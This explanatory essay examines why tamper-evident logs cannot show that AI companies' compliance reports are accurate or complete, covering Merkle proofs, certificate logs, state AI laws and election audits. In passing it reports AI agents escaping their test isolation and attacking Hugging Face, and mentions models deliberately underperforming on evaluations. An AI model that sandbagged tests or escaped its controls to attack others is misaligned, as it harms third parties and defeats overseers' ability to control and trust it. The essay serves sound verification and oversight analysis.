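# Why tamper-evident records cannot show that AI companies' reports are true

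## What a tamper-evident log proves and what it leaves open

A tamper-evident log is a record that people can add to, and whose readers can detect whether anyone has changed or removed an entry. Web browsers rely on such logs to monitor the certificates that identify websites, and software projects use them to record which versions of a program they released. These logs could also hold the reports that AI developers make about themselves, such as how much computation went into a model, what data they trained it on, and how many serious incidents they had.

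Readers can use a tamper-evident log to establish who made a report (the *reporter*, here usually an AI developer), roughly when, and that the wording hasn't changed. They can't establish from the log that the report was true when the developer filed it, or that the developer filed everything it should have. People easily confuse proof that a report is unaltered with proof that it is true or complete, partly because they use "verified" for both, and partly because the strong mathematics behind the log makes its contents seem more trustworthy.

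### How the log works

The basic tool is the *hash function*, a procedure that turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 always gives 256 bits. The same file always yields the same hash, changing one digit of the file yields a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. So if a company publishes a document's hash but keeps the document private, it cannot later pass off a different document as the original. A hash published for this purpose is a *commitment*.

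A *digital signature* ties a document to its author. The author publishes a public key, keeps the matching private key secret, and computes the signature from the document and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the document and the key. This works only if nobody can forge a signature, which is less certain as of December 2026. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) reports that researchers at the two companies found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that the internet relies on. The companies have not said which algorithms are affected, but they have said that the newer "post-quantum" standards from NIST, the US standards institute, are not. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) set 15 March 2027 as the date when Chrome will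 stop trusting certificate issuers' ECDSA P-256 keys, a common type. If outsiders can forge a log's signatures, readers can no longer tell who wrote what, so log operators will have to move to newer signature algorithms. Newer algorithms will not prevent an author from signing a false statement.

To pin down all its entries at once, a log typically uses a *Merkle tree*, a pyramid of hashes. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification from December 2021, give an exact construction. The operator hashes each entry, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until a single hash remains, the *tree head*. With eight entries the tree looks like this:

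```
                  head
             /            \
         abcd              efgh
        /    \            /    \
      ab      cd        ef      gh
     /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
    a    b  c    d    e    f  g    h
    |    |  |    |    |    |  |    |
    1    2  3    4    5    6  7    8
```

Here *a* is the hash of entry 1, *ab* is the hash of *a* and *b* joined, and so on up to the head. Changing one character in entry 6 changes *f*, and therefore *ef*, *efgh* and the head. (Laurie and colleagues add one marker byte before hashing an entry and a different one before hashing a pair, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.) The operator signs the head, a single number that fixes all eight entries and their order.

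Suppose a reader has a copy of entry 6 and the signed head, and wants to know whether the entry is in the log. The operator sends an *inclusion proof*, which here consists of the three hashes *e*, *gh* and *abcd*. The reader hashes the entry to get *f*, combines it with *e* to get *ef*, combines that with *gh* to get *efgh*, and combines that with *abcd*. If the result equals the signed head, entry 6 is in the log exactly as the reader has it. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log with a million entries needs about twenty hashes (2^20 is 1,048,576), or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

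A *consistency proof* shows that the log has only grown. For example, a reader might have saved the head when the log had six entries. That head was the hash of *abcd* and *ef*. Once the log has eight entries, the operator sends *abcd*, *ef* and *gh*. The reader checks that *abcd* and *ef* combine to give the old head, then builds the new head from all three. If both heads match, the first six entries are unchanged and the new ones come after them. This check requires the reader to have kept the old head. *Verifiable data structures*, transparency.dev's guide for people who build such logs, explains that if nobody has saved a head to compare against, an operator could alter a record and recompute the whole tree undetected.

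A dishonest operator can still keep two trees and show one to the regulator and the other to everybody else. Each tree is consistent with itself, so every proof passes for every reader. Laurie and colleagues admit that such a *split view* gets round their auditing mechanisms, and they conclude that readers have to treat each log as a trusted third party. The usual remedy is to use outside *witnesses*. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a witness signs each new head from the log only after checking a consistency proof against the heads it signed earlier. Under the *tlog cosignature* specification, which defines the format of these signatures, a reader can require a quorum of them before trusting any inclusion proof. If the quorum is a majority, an operator with two histories needs at least one witness to sign both, and an honest witness will refuse.

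At the time of that post, fifteen small dedicated witness devices were running with custodians in different places. The arrangement was still at an early stage, since one team was behind all of the devices and the post included a call for more independent operators. A bigger network would make split views harder, but it would not improve the contents of the log, because witnesses do not look at them. In transparency.dev's example of a log of firmware, the software built into devices, a witness cannot tell whether the firmware in an entry is legitimate.

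### A false entry that passes every check

Suppose a lab trains a large model using 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps developers count to measure training compute), and extra legal duties begin at 10^25. The lab writes "this model used 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP", less than a quarter of the real figure, signs the statement and submits it to a log run by someone else. It becomes entry 6 in the tree above.

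A careful regulator now runs every check. The signature is valid because the lab did sign. The inclusion proof is valid because combining *f* with *e*, then with *gh*, then with *abcd* gives the signed head. The regulator had saved the head when the log had six entries, and the consistency proof confirms that nobody has changed those six since. A quorum of witnesses has signed the new head, so the public sees the same history as the regulator. All these checks pass even though the reported figure is wrong by a factor of more than four.

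If an honest lab had entered 3.6 × 10^25, the hashes would be different, but every check would still pass. Passing the checks is therefore no evidence that an entry is true. This is because the checks use only the bytes the lab submitted and the hashes and signatures computed from those bytes, not the number of operations that actually ran on the lab's chips. Using a longer hash, adding a hundred witnesses or replacing the log with a public blockchain would not help, because these changes would only make the regulator more certain of something it already knew, that the lab wrote "8.4 × 10^24".

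Requiring the lab to log its evidence as well, such as a hash of the training run's internal records, would make later changes to those records detectable, but the lab could still falsify them before hashing them. The hash becomes useful when an inspector later demands the records and tests them, for example by redoing the run's calculations.

Four terms help to keep the different questions apart, and the invented lab can illustrate all of them.

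An entry has *integrity* if it has not changed since its author made it. Entry 6 has integrity, so a reader in ten years can be sure that the lab wrote 8.4 and not 3.6.

*Accuracy* is the property that an entry was true when its author made it. Entry 6 lacks it, and always did.

A log has *completeness* if every event that should have an entry has one. If the lab also trained another model that year, with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and filed nothing, all eight entries would still check out. Some logs can also produce a proof of non-inclusion, which establishes that a given entry is not in the log. This shows only that nobody recorded the event there, and the event may still have happened. Correct entries, however many, cannot establish a *negative claim*, a claim that something did not happen, such as "There were no other large training runs."

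*Independent ground truth* is evidence about a reported fact, obtained without going through the reporter. The regulator would have such evidence if, for example, a power company's own meter readings for the lab's data centre fit a training run four times as large as the lab reported. Nothing in the log counts, because the lab supplied it.

Engineers also use "completeness" in a narrower sense. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a log of the occasions on which an AI service passes a user's private data to outsiders. Its "integrity and completeness" requirement is that a user who asks for the records gets back every entry the log holds for that user, unaltered. This protects against an operator who hides entries, but not, by itself, against an event that was never logged. The paper therefore also requires the service to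 write the entry before the data leaves, and to hold the data back if it cannot write the entry. This works because the data can leave only through software whose identity the user can check, using measurements signed by the hardware. Ordinary corporate reporting has no such safeguard, so a company can start a training run or suffer an incident without anything forcing it to make a log entry first.

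### What the internet standard promises

The engineers who design these logs already know this. In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published RFC 9943, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues. It describes a general architecture for logs of signed statements. They wrote it for software supply chains, where a typical statement is a list of a program's components or the result of a security scan, but the design does not depend on the subject, and a statement about training compute would easily fit.

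The process is close to what a notary does. An *issuer* signs a statement and sends it to a *transparency service*, which runs the log. The service checks the signature, applies its published registration policy, adds the statement to the log and returns a *receipt* containing an inclusion proof. A policy may also require checks on the content, so a service could refuse a compute report that lacks a figure or gives it in the wrong unit. But it could hardly refuse a report because the figure is wrong, since it has no other figure to compare it with. The service may not receive the content at all, because an issuer can register just the hash of a large or sensitive document.

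Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge in their security section that issuers can make false statements, on purpose or by mistake, and that "registering a Statement only proves it was produced by an Issuer". Issuers can also refuse to register statements, or register some and withhold others. The first limit concerns accuracy and the second completeness. To guard against withholding, Birkholz and colleagues advise readers not to accept a statement that comes without a receipt from a service they trust. This helps when an issuer hands over a statement it has kept out of the log, but not when the issuer says nothing at all. They offer no technical remedy for false statements. The same issuer can register a correction, other issuers can register statements that contradict it, and readers decide whom to believe.

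What does the log add, then? Their answer is accountability, and in the case of the invented lab one can say fairly exactly what that comes to. The lab cannot deny having reported 8.4 × 10^24, because its signature is on the entry. It could claim that a thief had used its key, but it would have to do so publicly and explain why it had not raised the alarm earlier. It cannot quietly revise the figure either. A corrected entry is possible and even welcome, but the original stays visible beside it. And it cannot backdate. A statement that it slips in today would have to appear under heads that readers and witnesses saved months ago, and those heads no longer change. (The timing is only approximate in the other direction. The log records when the service added a statement, and the issuer may have written it well before.)

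A tamper-evident log matters most when outside evidence turns up late. Suppose an engineer leaves the lab after two years and describes a run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Without a log, the lab might say that it never gave a figure, or that it meant a different model. With a log, the lab has committed to its account before knowing what evidence would emerge. For much the same reason, Birkholz and colleagues expect reputable issuers to review their statements carefully before signing them, which seems plausible. But this incentive depends on the chance that someone eventually discovers a false statement, and the log does not create that chance.

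### Why the method works for website certificates

The best-known log of this type, which lists website certificates, has a good record of exposing false entries. When a browser makes an encrypted connection to a website, the site presents a *certificate*, a signed file stating that a certain cryptographic key belongs to an address such as example.com. A company or agency called a *certificate authority* issues the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the address. A certificate issued without that check is a false statement, and it is dangerous because whoever holds its private key can pose as the site. In 2011, hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates.

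That attack prompted the introduction of *Certificate Transparency*, a set of public tamper-evident logs of certificates. When a certificate authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed timestamp, which is in effect a promise to publish the entry within a fixed delay. Laurie and colleagues say that the logs do not detect wrongly issued certificates and depend on interested parties, such as the owners of the addresses, to watch for them. The owner of example.com knows which certificates it asked for, so it can recognise any other as false without asking the authority. The owner already has independent ground truth and a strong motive to use it, and the log lets the owner see the claims that need checking.

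A certificate kept out of the logs will not work in many browsers, because they require proof that at least two logs have received it. Anyone who finds an unlogged certificate from a recognised authority may also submit it. The comparison with AI seems weaker here. A certificate is useful only when its holder presents it to a browser, which can then check for the logs' proof, whereas a trained model runs equally well whether or not its developer ever filed a report.

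Even with these advantages, detection can be slow. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address belonging to the network company Cloudflare, which had not asked for them. Cloudflare uses the address for a public DNS resolver, which translates website names into numerical addresses for millions of devices. The certificates named a fictional company, "TEST D.D.", and listed domain names such as test.hr, most of which nobody had registered. Fina told iTnews that staff had entered the wrong IP addresses during internal testing, and that it had published the certificates in the logs as part of standard procedure (*Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*).

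So the false entries were publicly visible. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Fina issued the first of the twelve certificates on 18 February 2024. It revoked five within about half an hour of issuing them, but the other seven remained in force for periods ranging from nine days to more than three months. Nobody raised a public alarm until 1 September 2025, over eighteen months after the first certificate, when someone posted about the problem on an online forum. Cloudflare mishandled two reports sent directly to it over the next two days, and noticed the problem only when a message reached a public mailing list on 3 September. Fina had revoked all the certificates by the next morning.

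Few readers of certificate logs are better equipped than Cloudflare, which operates such logs itself and runs a monitoring service that warns customers about unexpected certificates. Yet by its own account it failed three times. Its system did not send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses such as 1.1.1.1. It had not built good enough filters, and its staff could not manually keep up with so many names and certificates. It also had not switched on alerts for all its own domains, because the alerts were so noisy.

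The detection was also, in Cloudflare's words, "a lucky one", because Fina could have left these certificates out of the logs. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most programs that connect to a DNS resolver do not, so unlogged certificates would still have worked with any of those programs that trusted Fina. Windows trusted Fina by default, while Chrome, Firefox, Apple and Android did not. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, but it could not be certain.

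Fina's assurance about the private keys is more like an AI company's report than the certificates are. Fina told Cloudflare that the keys had never left its controlled environment and that it had destroyed them immediately. Cloudflare replied in its post that it had no way to verify this, and kept looking for signs of misuse. Cloudflare could check the certificate entries against its own knowledge, but only Fina had seen how the keys were handled, so signing and logging the assurance would not have helped Cloudflare verify it. A lab's statement that a model took 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or that it had two serious incidents last year, is also about something that happened inside the company, and outsiders would probably not recognise a false entry.

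## Which AI reports need evidence from outside the company

Outsiders can check some AI reports far more easily than others. Anyone can check what a company's published safety policy says by reading a dated copy. Checking a test score or a security measure requires access to the company's model or premises. Even full access to the company's records may not be enough to check reports of training compute, training data or incident counts, because the company wrote those records too. In that case, outsiders need evidence from a source independent of the company.

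### What four laws require companies to report

Under the EU AI Act, companies that put a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks) on the EU market must document how they trained and tested it, give that documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request, and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 FLOP, the company must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents to the AI Office. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. But the Act does not require anyone to check every report.

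California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and puts most of its duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year. Under the law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these large developers must publish and follow a *safety framework*, which describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery. The office must review the incident reports, but the law requires no audit. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to manage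 and disclose risks while government bodies verify their claims, and adds that California will have to strengthen the evaluation and assessment this depends on.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed amendments in March 2026 that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The two laws have the same thresholds and require the same main contents in frameworks and transparency reports. Developers must report a critical safety incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers must also file a statement of their owners, addresses and contact persons, and renew it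 every two years. The office reviews incident reports, but again the law requires no audit.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, uses the same thresholds and requires much the same reports. Incident reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, also within 72 hours. One large difference from the other two states is that large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the same later date for the frameworks.

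None of the three state laws requires a transparency report to state the amount of training compute, although that amount determines whether the law applies to a developer. California's legislators seem to have noticed this problem, since they told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year to help make them "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

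### Four questions to ask of any report

1. Can an outsider recompute the claim from material the company has handed over?
2. Does anyone outside the company hold a separate trace of the event?
3. Is it a negative claim?
4. Does it depend on the company's own judgement of what counts?

A claim about a public document is the easiest to recompute, since readers only have to read the document. They need the log only to confirm which text the company published and when. For confidential material, the company can log a commitment instead, and California's SB 53 offers an obvious use for one. A developer may black out trade secrets in its published framework, but it must keep the blacked-out text for five years. The law does not require the developer to log a hash of the full version on the day of publication, but if it did so, an inspector who asked for that version in the fourth year could tell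 whether the company had rewritten it since.

Access to a company's own records can't fully verify its reports, because staff could have falsified the records. A separate record, such as a cloud provider's bills or the server logs of a business that an AI agent broke into, is an independent check only if the reporting company could neither edit that record nor decide whether anyone would see it.

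Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, explain why negative claims are harder to check. A state can show that it has an AI capability by using it. To show that it lacks one, it may have to provide a lot of varied evidence, and it can hardly prove that it has no hidden team. Inspectors therefore start from what the other side has declared, look independently for omissions and inconsistencies, and use limits on the supply of some inputs. Suppose a company's chips can perform at most 2 × 10^26 operations in a year, and inspectors have accounted for 1.9 × 10^26. Any undeclared training on those chips then used at most 10^25. This argument fails if the company has chips that the inspectors don't know about, so outsiders also need to check the chip count.

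A positive claim can contain a negative one. For example, "We had two serious incidents last year" also means that there was no third.

In other cases both sides agree on the facts but disagree about what to call them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, says that the company's decision on whether a model has reached a risk threshold rests partly on "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Someone else could reach a different decision from the same evidence without either side having lied. More evidence may not settle such a disagreement. Settling it takes a definition that both sides fixed in advance, or an outsider with the authority to decide.

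| Report | Can an outsider recompute it? | Separate trace outside? | Negative claim? | Company's own judgement? | What checking it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes, by reading it | Yes, anyone can keep a copy | No | Not in the wording, often in the meaning | A log suffices |
| Identity of a released model | Yes for a downloadable model; otherwise only on the company's servers | Downloaded copies, or users' saved answers | No | Little | A log suffices for a downloadable model; a log plus access for a hosted one |
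| Evaluation results | Yes, with the same model and settings | Sometimes, from outside testers | Only if the claim is that the model cannot do something | In choosing tests and setting thresholds | A log plus access |
| Security measures | Partly, by inspection and testing | Sometimes, with the victim of a breach | Often, as in "nobody has stolen the model" | In deciding what is adequate | A log plus access for the measures; independent ground truth for "no breaches" |
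| Training compute | Partly, from records the company could have falsified | Often, with suppliers of power, chips or cloud services | Yes, if the claim is that there were no other large runs | In deciding which work to include | Independent ground truth |
| Training data | Partly, from the company's training records | Rarely | Often, as in "we did not use this data" | In deciding how to describe it | A log plus access for the listed data; independent ground truth for omissions |
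| Incident counts | No | Sometimes, with victims or users | Yes, every total is partly one | Yes, heavily | Independent ground truth and a shared definition |

Independent ground truth is sometimes within reach. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the amount of compute and the origin of training data among the things that outsiders can verify now or in the near future. It gives less hope for verifying a model's inner workings, which nobody can yet reliably do for another party.

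### Safety frameworks

A published framework is mainly a set of promises, so readers first need to establish exactly what it said on a given date. Outsiders can keep this record themselves. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to web pages, recorded different hashes for the web page about OpenAI's framework on 2 and 4 September 2026. OpenAI had made a trivial change, removing a link to an article about a security incident and adding one to a safety overview of its new model, GPT-6 Astra. The same method would also expose a deleted promise.

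In September 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, used dated public texts in this way when it accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its framework in May and committed to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk. These are cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down the model. OpenAI was to give each model a risk tier from one to three in every category. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but published no tiers for any of them in the system cards, the documents that describe a model and its safety tests.

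OpenAI answered that it was "confident" it had complied with the law. It had assessed the models under another internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. Under that framework, it had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. The Midas Project objects that the framework has no assessment for loss of control.

Readers can settle a good part of this dispute from the public texts. Anyone can check the claim that the tiers are missing by reading the system cards in full. The texts also weaken OpenAI's defence somewhat. SB 53 requires a company to summarise the assessments it carries out under the framework it adopted for that law. OpenAI names the Frontier Governance Framework as that document, though it adds that the two policies together describe its practices. In OpenAI's favour, it promised to estimate risks with tiers only "where appropriate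 and practicable", and it defined no tiers for harmful manipulation, where it called its approach exploratory. A court would have to decide whether OpenAI broke the law, and only the state's attorney general can bring the case. Finding out whether OpenAI assessed loss of control privately and did not publish the result would require access to the company.

An earlier complaint by the Midas Project, about the model GPT-5.3-Codex, depended more on interpretation. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) in February that the wording of its Preparedness Framework was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require extra safeguards only when a model had both high cyber risk and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked this autonomy. A log could prove which words OpenAI had published before the release, but not which reading was correct or how autonomous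 the model was.

### Evaluation results and the identity of a model

An outsider can check a claim such as "the model solved 62% of these 500 tasks" by running the test again, but they must use the same model. Some developers let anyone download a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produced. These developers can log a hash of the weights, and anyone who downloads them can compute the hash and compare it with the logged one.

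People who use a hosted model over the internet see only its answers. The company could log the hash of one model and run another, perhaps a cheaper compressed version, and the hash would not reveal the swap. Users who repeat saved questions might notice that the answers had changed, but a new safety filter could have the same effect. An inspector can be sure which model is running only with access to the servers, or with hardware that can prove it.

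The tester also needs the company's settings: the exact questions and instructions, the tools the model could use, its time limit, the number of attempts it had, how the company graded the answers, and whether any safety filters were on. A model that refuses a dangerous request in its public version may comply in the version that the company tested. The state laws require only summaries of such tests. Illinois wants the summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", which will make figures easier to compare but will not give outside testers access to the model.

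A second run with identical settings will rarely produce exactly the same score, because models usually generate text partly at random. For 500 independent tasks and a true average score of 62%, this randomness gives the score a standard deviation of at most √(0.62 × 0.38 / 500), about 2.2 percentage points. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of at most 3.1 points. So a rerun that gives 59% is consistent with the company's figure, but one that gives 50% is almost four standard deviations away and needs explaining.

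A company can exploit this randomness by running the test ten times and reporting only the best run. Its figure will then be up to 3.3 points too high on average, and an outsider who reran the test once could not tell that from luck. Ten reruns would reduce the outsider's error to about 0.7 points. Requiring the company to log its test plan, including the number of runs, before it starts also helps, although it could still do unrecorded runs first.

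A low score on a dangerous skill also doesn't prove that the model lacks the skill. A model that breaks into a computer in a test can clearly do so, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt or better tools. OpenAI accepts this in its framework, where it treats a one-time attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling". Some models can also underperform deliberately, which OpenAI gives as an example for the lowest of its loss-of-control tiers. Such a model might do so again when the test is rerun. A rerun can therefore confirm a low score, but testing the claim that the model lacks the skill requires the freedom to try other methods.

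Developers are often reluctant to give outsiders that much access, and outside testers want to keep their questions secret because a developer that sees them could train the model on them. The UN board's scientists suggest *confidential computing*, a feature of recent chips. The developer supplies the model, the tester supplies the questions, and both review the code that will run. Neither learns anything about the other's material except the final result. The scientists think some forms of this are already possible, but the secrecy would probably not hold against every state-level attacker.

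### Security measures

OpenAI reports in its framework that it encrypts the weights of unreleased models, requires several people to approve access to them, and monitors its systems continuously. It also cites outside assessments, including SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. Assessors gather this kind of evidence at the company itself, for instance by asking an employee to try to copy the weights without approval. Testers can also try to break in, which proves a weakness if they succeed. A failed attempt doesn't prove the systems are secure, because the testers may have missed a weakness and the company may change its systems the following week.

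In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. California sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and with constant oversight, but had ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents were escaping. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI's earlier assurances were misleading.

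According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. If that is right, an honest employee could have logged the statement "our test environment is secure" while the attack was under way. Hugging Face had separate evidence of the attack because the agents had broken into its systems. If a thief had quietly copied OpenAI's model weights instead, there might have been no outside victim to notice, and even OpenAI might not have known that the statement "nobody has stolen our model" was false.

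## How elections check a machine count against paper ballots

Elections face a similar problem with voting machines. A machine records the votes, adds them up and reports a winner, but its software may contain errors, or someone may have tampered with it. To guard against this, several US states now keep paper ballots, which the counting machine can't rewrite, and check a random sample of them by hand. This is a very good test of the count, as long as the paper shows what the voters chose.

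### A record the machine cannot rewrite

Suppose a voter touches candidate A's name on a screen, but a programming error makes the machine store a vote for B. The machine could sign that record and submit it to a tamper-evident log, where it would remain a vote for B. A recount wouldn't reveal the error, because the machine would add up the same stored votes. Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, describe this weakness in machines that store votes only in electronic memory. Officials have no independently made set of records to compare with the machine's.

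Rivest and Wack think it is impractical to prove that voting software is correct, because finding every error in a large program is either impossible or extremely expensive. Confirming that a machine runs the certified software doesn't rule out errors in that software. Test votes can't rule out cheating either. Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020) point out in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters* that a machine can be programmed to behave properly in tests and cheat in use, as Volkswagen's cars were with their emissions. Rivest (2008) sums up the alternative in *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems* as "Verify the election results, not the voting system".

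Rivest and Wack call a voting system *software-independent* if an undetected fault or alteration in its software "cannot cause an undetectable change or error in an election outcome". The software may still report the wrong winner, but the error must leave evidence that people can find without trusting the software. In the *weak* form, officials can detect the error but may have to rerun the election. The *strong* form also lets them correct the outcome without a rerun. A paper trail gives the strong form if the law lets officials count the paper as the official ballots and name the right winner, and the weak form if the paper can only be used to reveal errors.

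*SOBA* (Benaloh, Jones and colleagues, 2011) describes two failures that show the value of paper. In 2004, a programming error in the voting machines of Carteret County, North Carolina, permanently lost more than 4,000 votes and cast doubt on the result of a statewide contest. In 2006, misconfigured scanners in Pottawattamie County, Iowa, miscounted absentee ballots in every contest of a primary and changed the outcomes of two. The Iowa ballots were on paper, so the county recounted them by hand and corrected the errors.

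The US guidelines for voting systems adopted software independence as a principle in 2021. Software independence only makes it possible to detect a wrong outcome, and someone still has to check the paper ballots. *A Declaration of Software Independence* (Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adds that the original definition, read literally, would allow a system that raises an alarm after every election, because it does not penalize false alarms. A useful check has to detect wrong outcomes with a known probability without raising alarms about correct ones.

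### Fixing the record before choosing the sample

*Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues, 2017) defines a *risk-limiting audit* as one that has at least a 1 − α chance of correcting the reported outcome if it is wrong, and never changes it if it is right. Here α is the *risk limit*, and the "right" outcome is whatever a full, accurate hand count of the paper ballots would show. With a 5% risk limit, officials could meet this definition by holding a lottery with a 95% chance of a full hand count and a 5% chance of doing nothing. Practical methods give the same guarantee with much less counting when the reported outcome is right.

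Officials must first set down the claim they will test. They draw up a *ballot manifest*, which lists the batches of paper ballots and the number of ballots in each. If they plan to compare individual ballots with the machine's readings, they also export its *cast vote records*, which show how it read each ballot. Washington Administrative Code section 434-261-116 requires counties to keep the manifest independent of the voting system. Otherwise, a system that had lost a batch could also leave it off the manifest.

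The Colorado Secretary of State's *Election Rules* (2024) require a county to confirm that the number of cast vote records matches the number of ballots on the manifest, and that the votes in those records add up to the reported totals. The county must then hash the file of records and upload it by the tenth day after the election, which commits the county to those records before anyone compares them with the paper ballots.

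Officials choose the sample only after that. Verified Voting, a US nonprofit, says Colorado holds a public meeting on the thirteenth day after the election to set the *seed*, a random number that determines which ballots the auditors will pull. At the meeting for the November 2025 election, the seed's twenty digits came from twenty rolls of ten-sided dice, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025).

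A published procedure turns the seed into a list of ballot numbers. Lindeman and Stark (2012) recommend one based on SHA-256, so that any observer who knows the seed can recompute the list. If the manifest has three batches of 230, 312 and 280 ballots, for example, number 254 is the 24th ballot in the second batch.

Officials must draw the sample after the county has committed to its file of cast vote records. Suppose someone has falsified 5% of the records, and officials will check 60 ballots. A cheat who knows in advance which 60 they will check can leave those records correct, and the audit will find nothing. If officials draw the sample after the commitment, the chance that all 60 ballots miss the false records is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. Nobody should be able to control the random seed that determines the sample, either. In a 2011 audit in Merced County, California, each of the four people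 present supplied two of the seed's digits, so even three of them working together could not have dictated the sample. Inspectors could sample an AI developer's records in the same way if they had independent evidence to compare the sample with.

Publishing every cast vote record would let anyone add up the votes, but it could endanger the secret ballot. Benaloh and colleagues mention a sample ballot from Tulsa, Oklahoma, with 18 contests and over 589,000 possible combinations of votes. Someone buying votes could ask for a rare combination and then look for it in the published file. Benaloh and colleagues propose publishing the votes for each contest separately. Officials would also publish a commitment to the hidden list that links those votes to ballots, and the audit would check the links for the ballots it samples.

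### Updating the evidence after each ballot

In a *ballot-polling* audit, officials look at randomly chosen paper ballots and don't need the machine's reading of each one. The standard method comes from Lindeman, Stark and Yates, in *BRAVO*, and Stark (2022) calls it the simplest and most widely tried. It builds on a test by the statistician Abraham Wald. In a contest between two candidates, let *s* be the reported winner's share of the vote. The auditors keep a running number *T*, which starts at 1, and update it after every ballot:

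```
vote for the reported winner:   multiply T by s / 0.5
vote for the reported loser:    multiply T by (1 - s) / 0.5
accept the reported outcome when T reaches 1 / α
```

Each factor is how many times as likely such a ballot would be if the winner really had the share *s* than if the contest were tied. If *s* is 0.55, a vote for the winner multiplies *T* by 1.1 and a vote for the loser multiplies it by 0.9. With a 5% risk limit, the auditors stop when *T* reaches 20.

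Logarithms give the expected length of this audit. A vote for the winner adds 0.09531 to the natural logarithm of *T*, and a vote for the loser subtracts 0.10536. If the reported share is correct, the average gain per ballot is 0.55 × 0.09531 − 0.45 × 0.10536, or about 0.00501. The logarithm must rise from 0 to ln 20, which is 2.996. Dividing 2.996 by 0.00501 gives about 598, so the auditors should expect to examine about 600 ballots.

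Multiplication confirms this. If 600 ballots split 330 to 270, exactly as reported, *T* is 1.1^330 × 0.9^270, or 20.2, just past the threshold. If they split evenly, *T* is only about 0.05. The length of an audit depends on which ballots are drawn, and this one would end early if the first 32 were all for the winner. Lindeman and Stark expect 480 ballots for the same share, but they use a looser 10% risk limit and allow for a small error in the reported share.

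Auditors can look at *T* after every ballot, stop as soon as it reaches 20, and still keep the risk below 5%. Suppose the contest was a tie. The next ballot is equally likely to multiply *T* by 1.1 or by 0.9, so the average factor is 1, and the average value of *T* stays at 1 however many ballots the auditors draw. If *T* had more than a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20, that average would have to be above 1. If the reported winner actually lost, *T* tends to shrink, and the chance of reaching 20 is even smaller.

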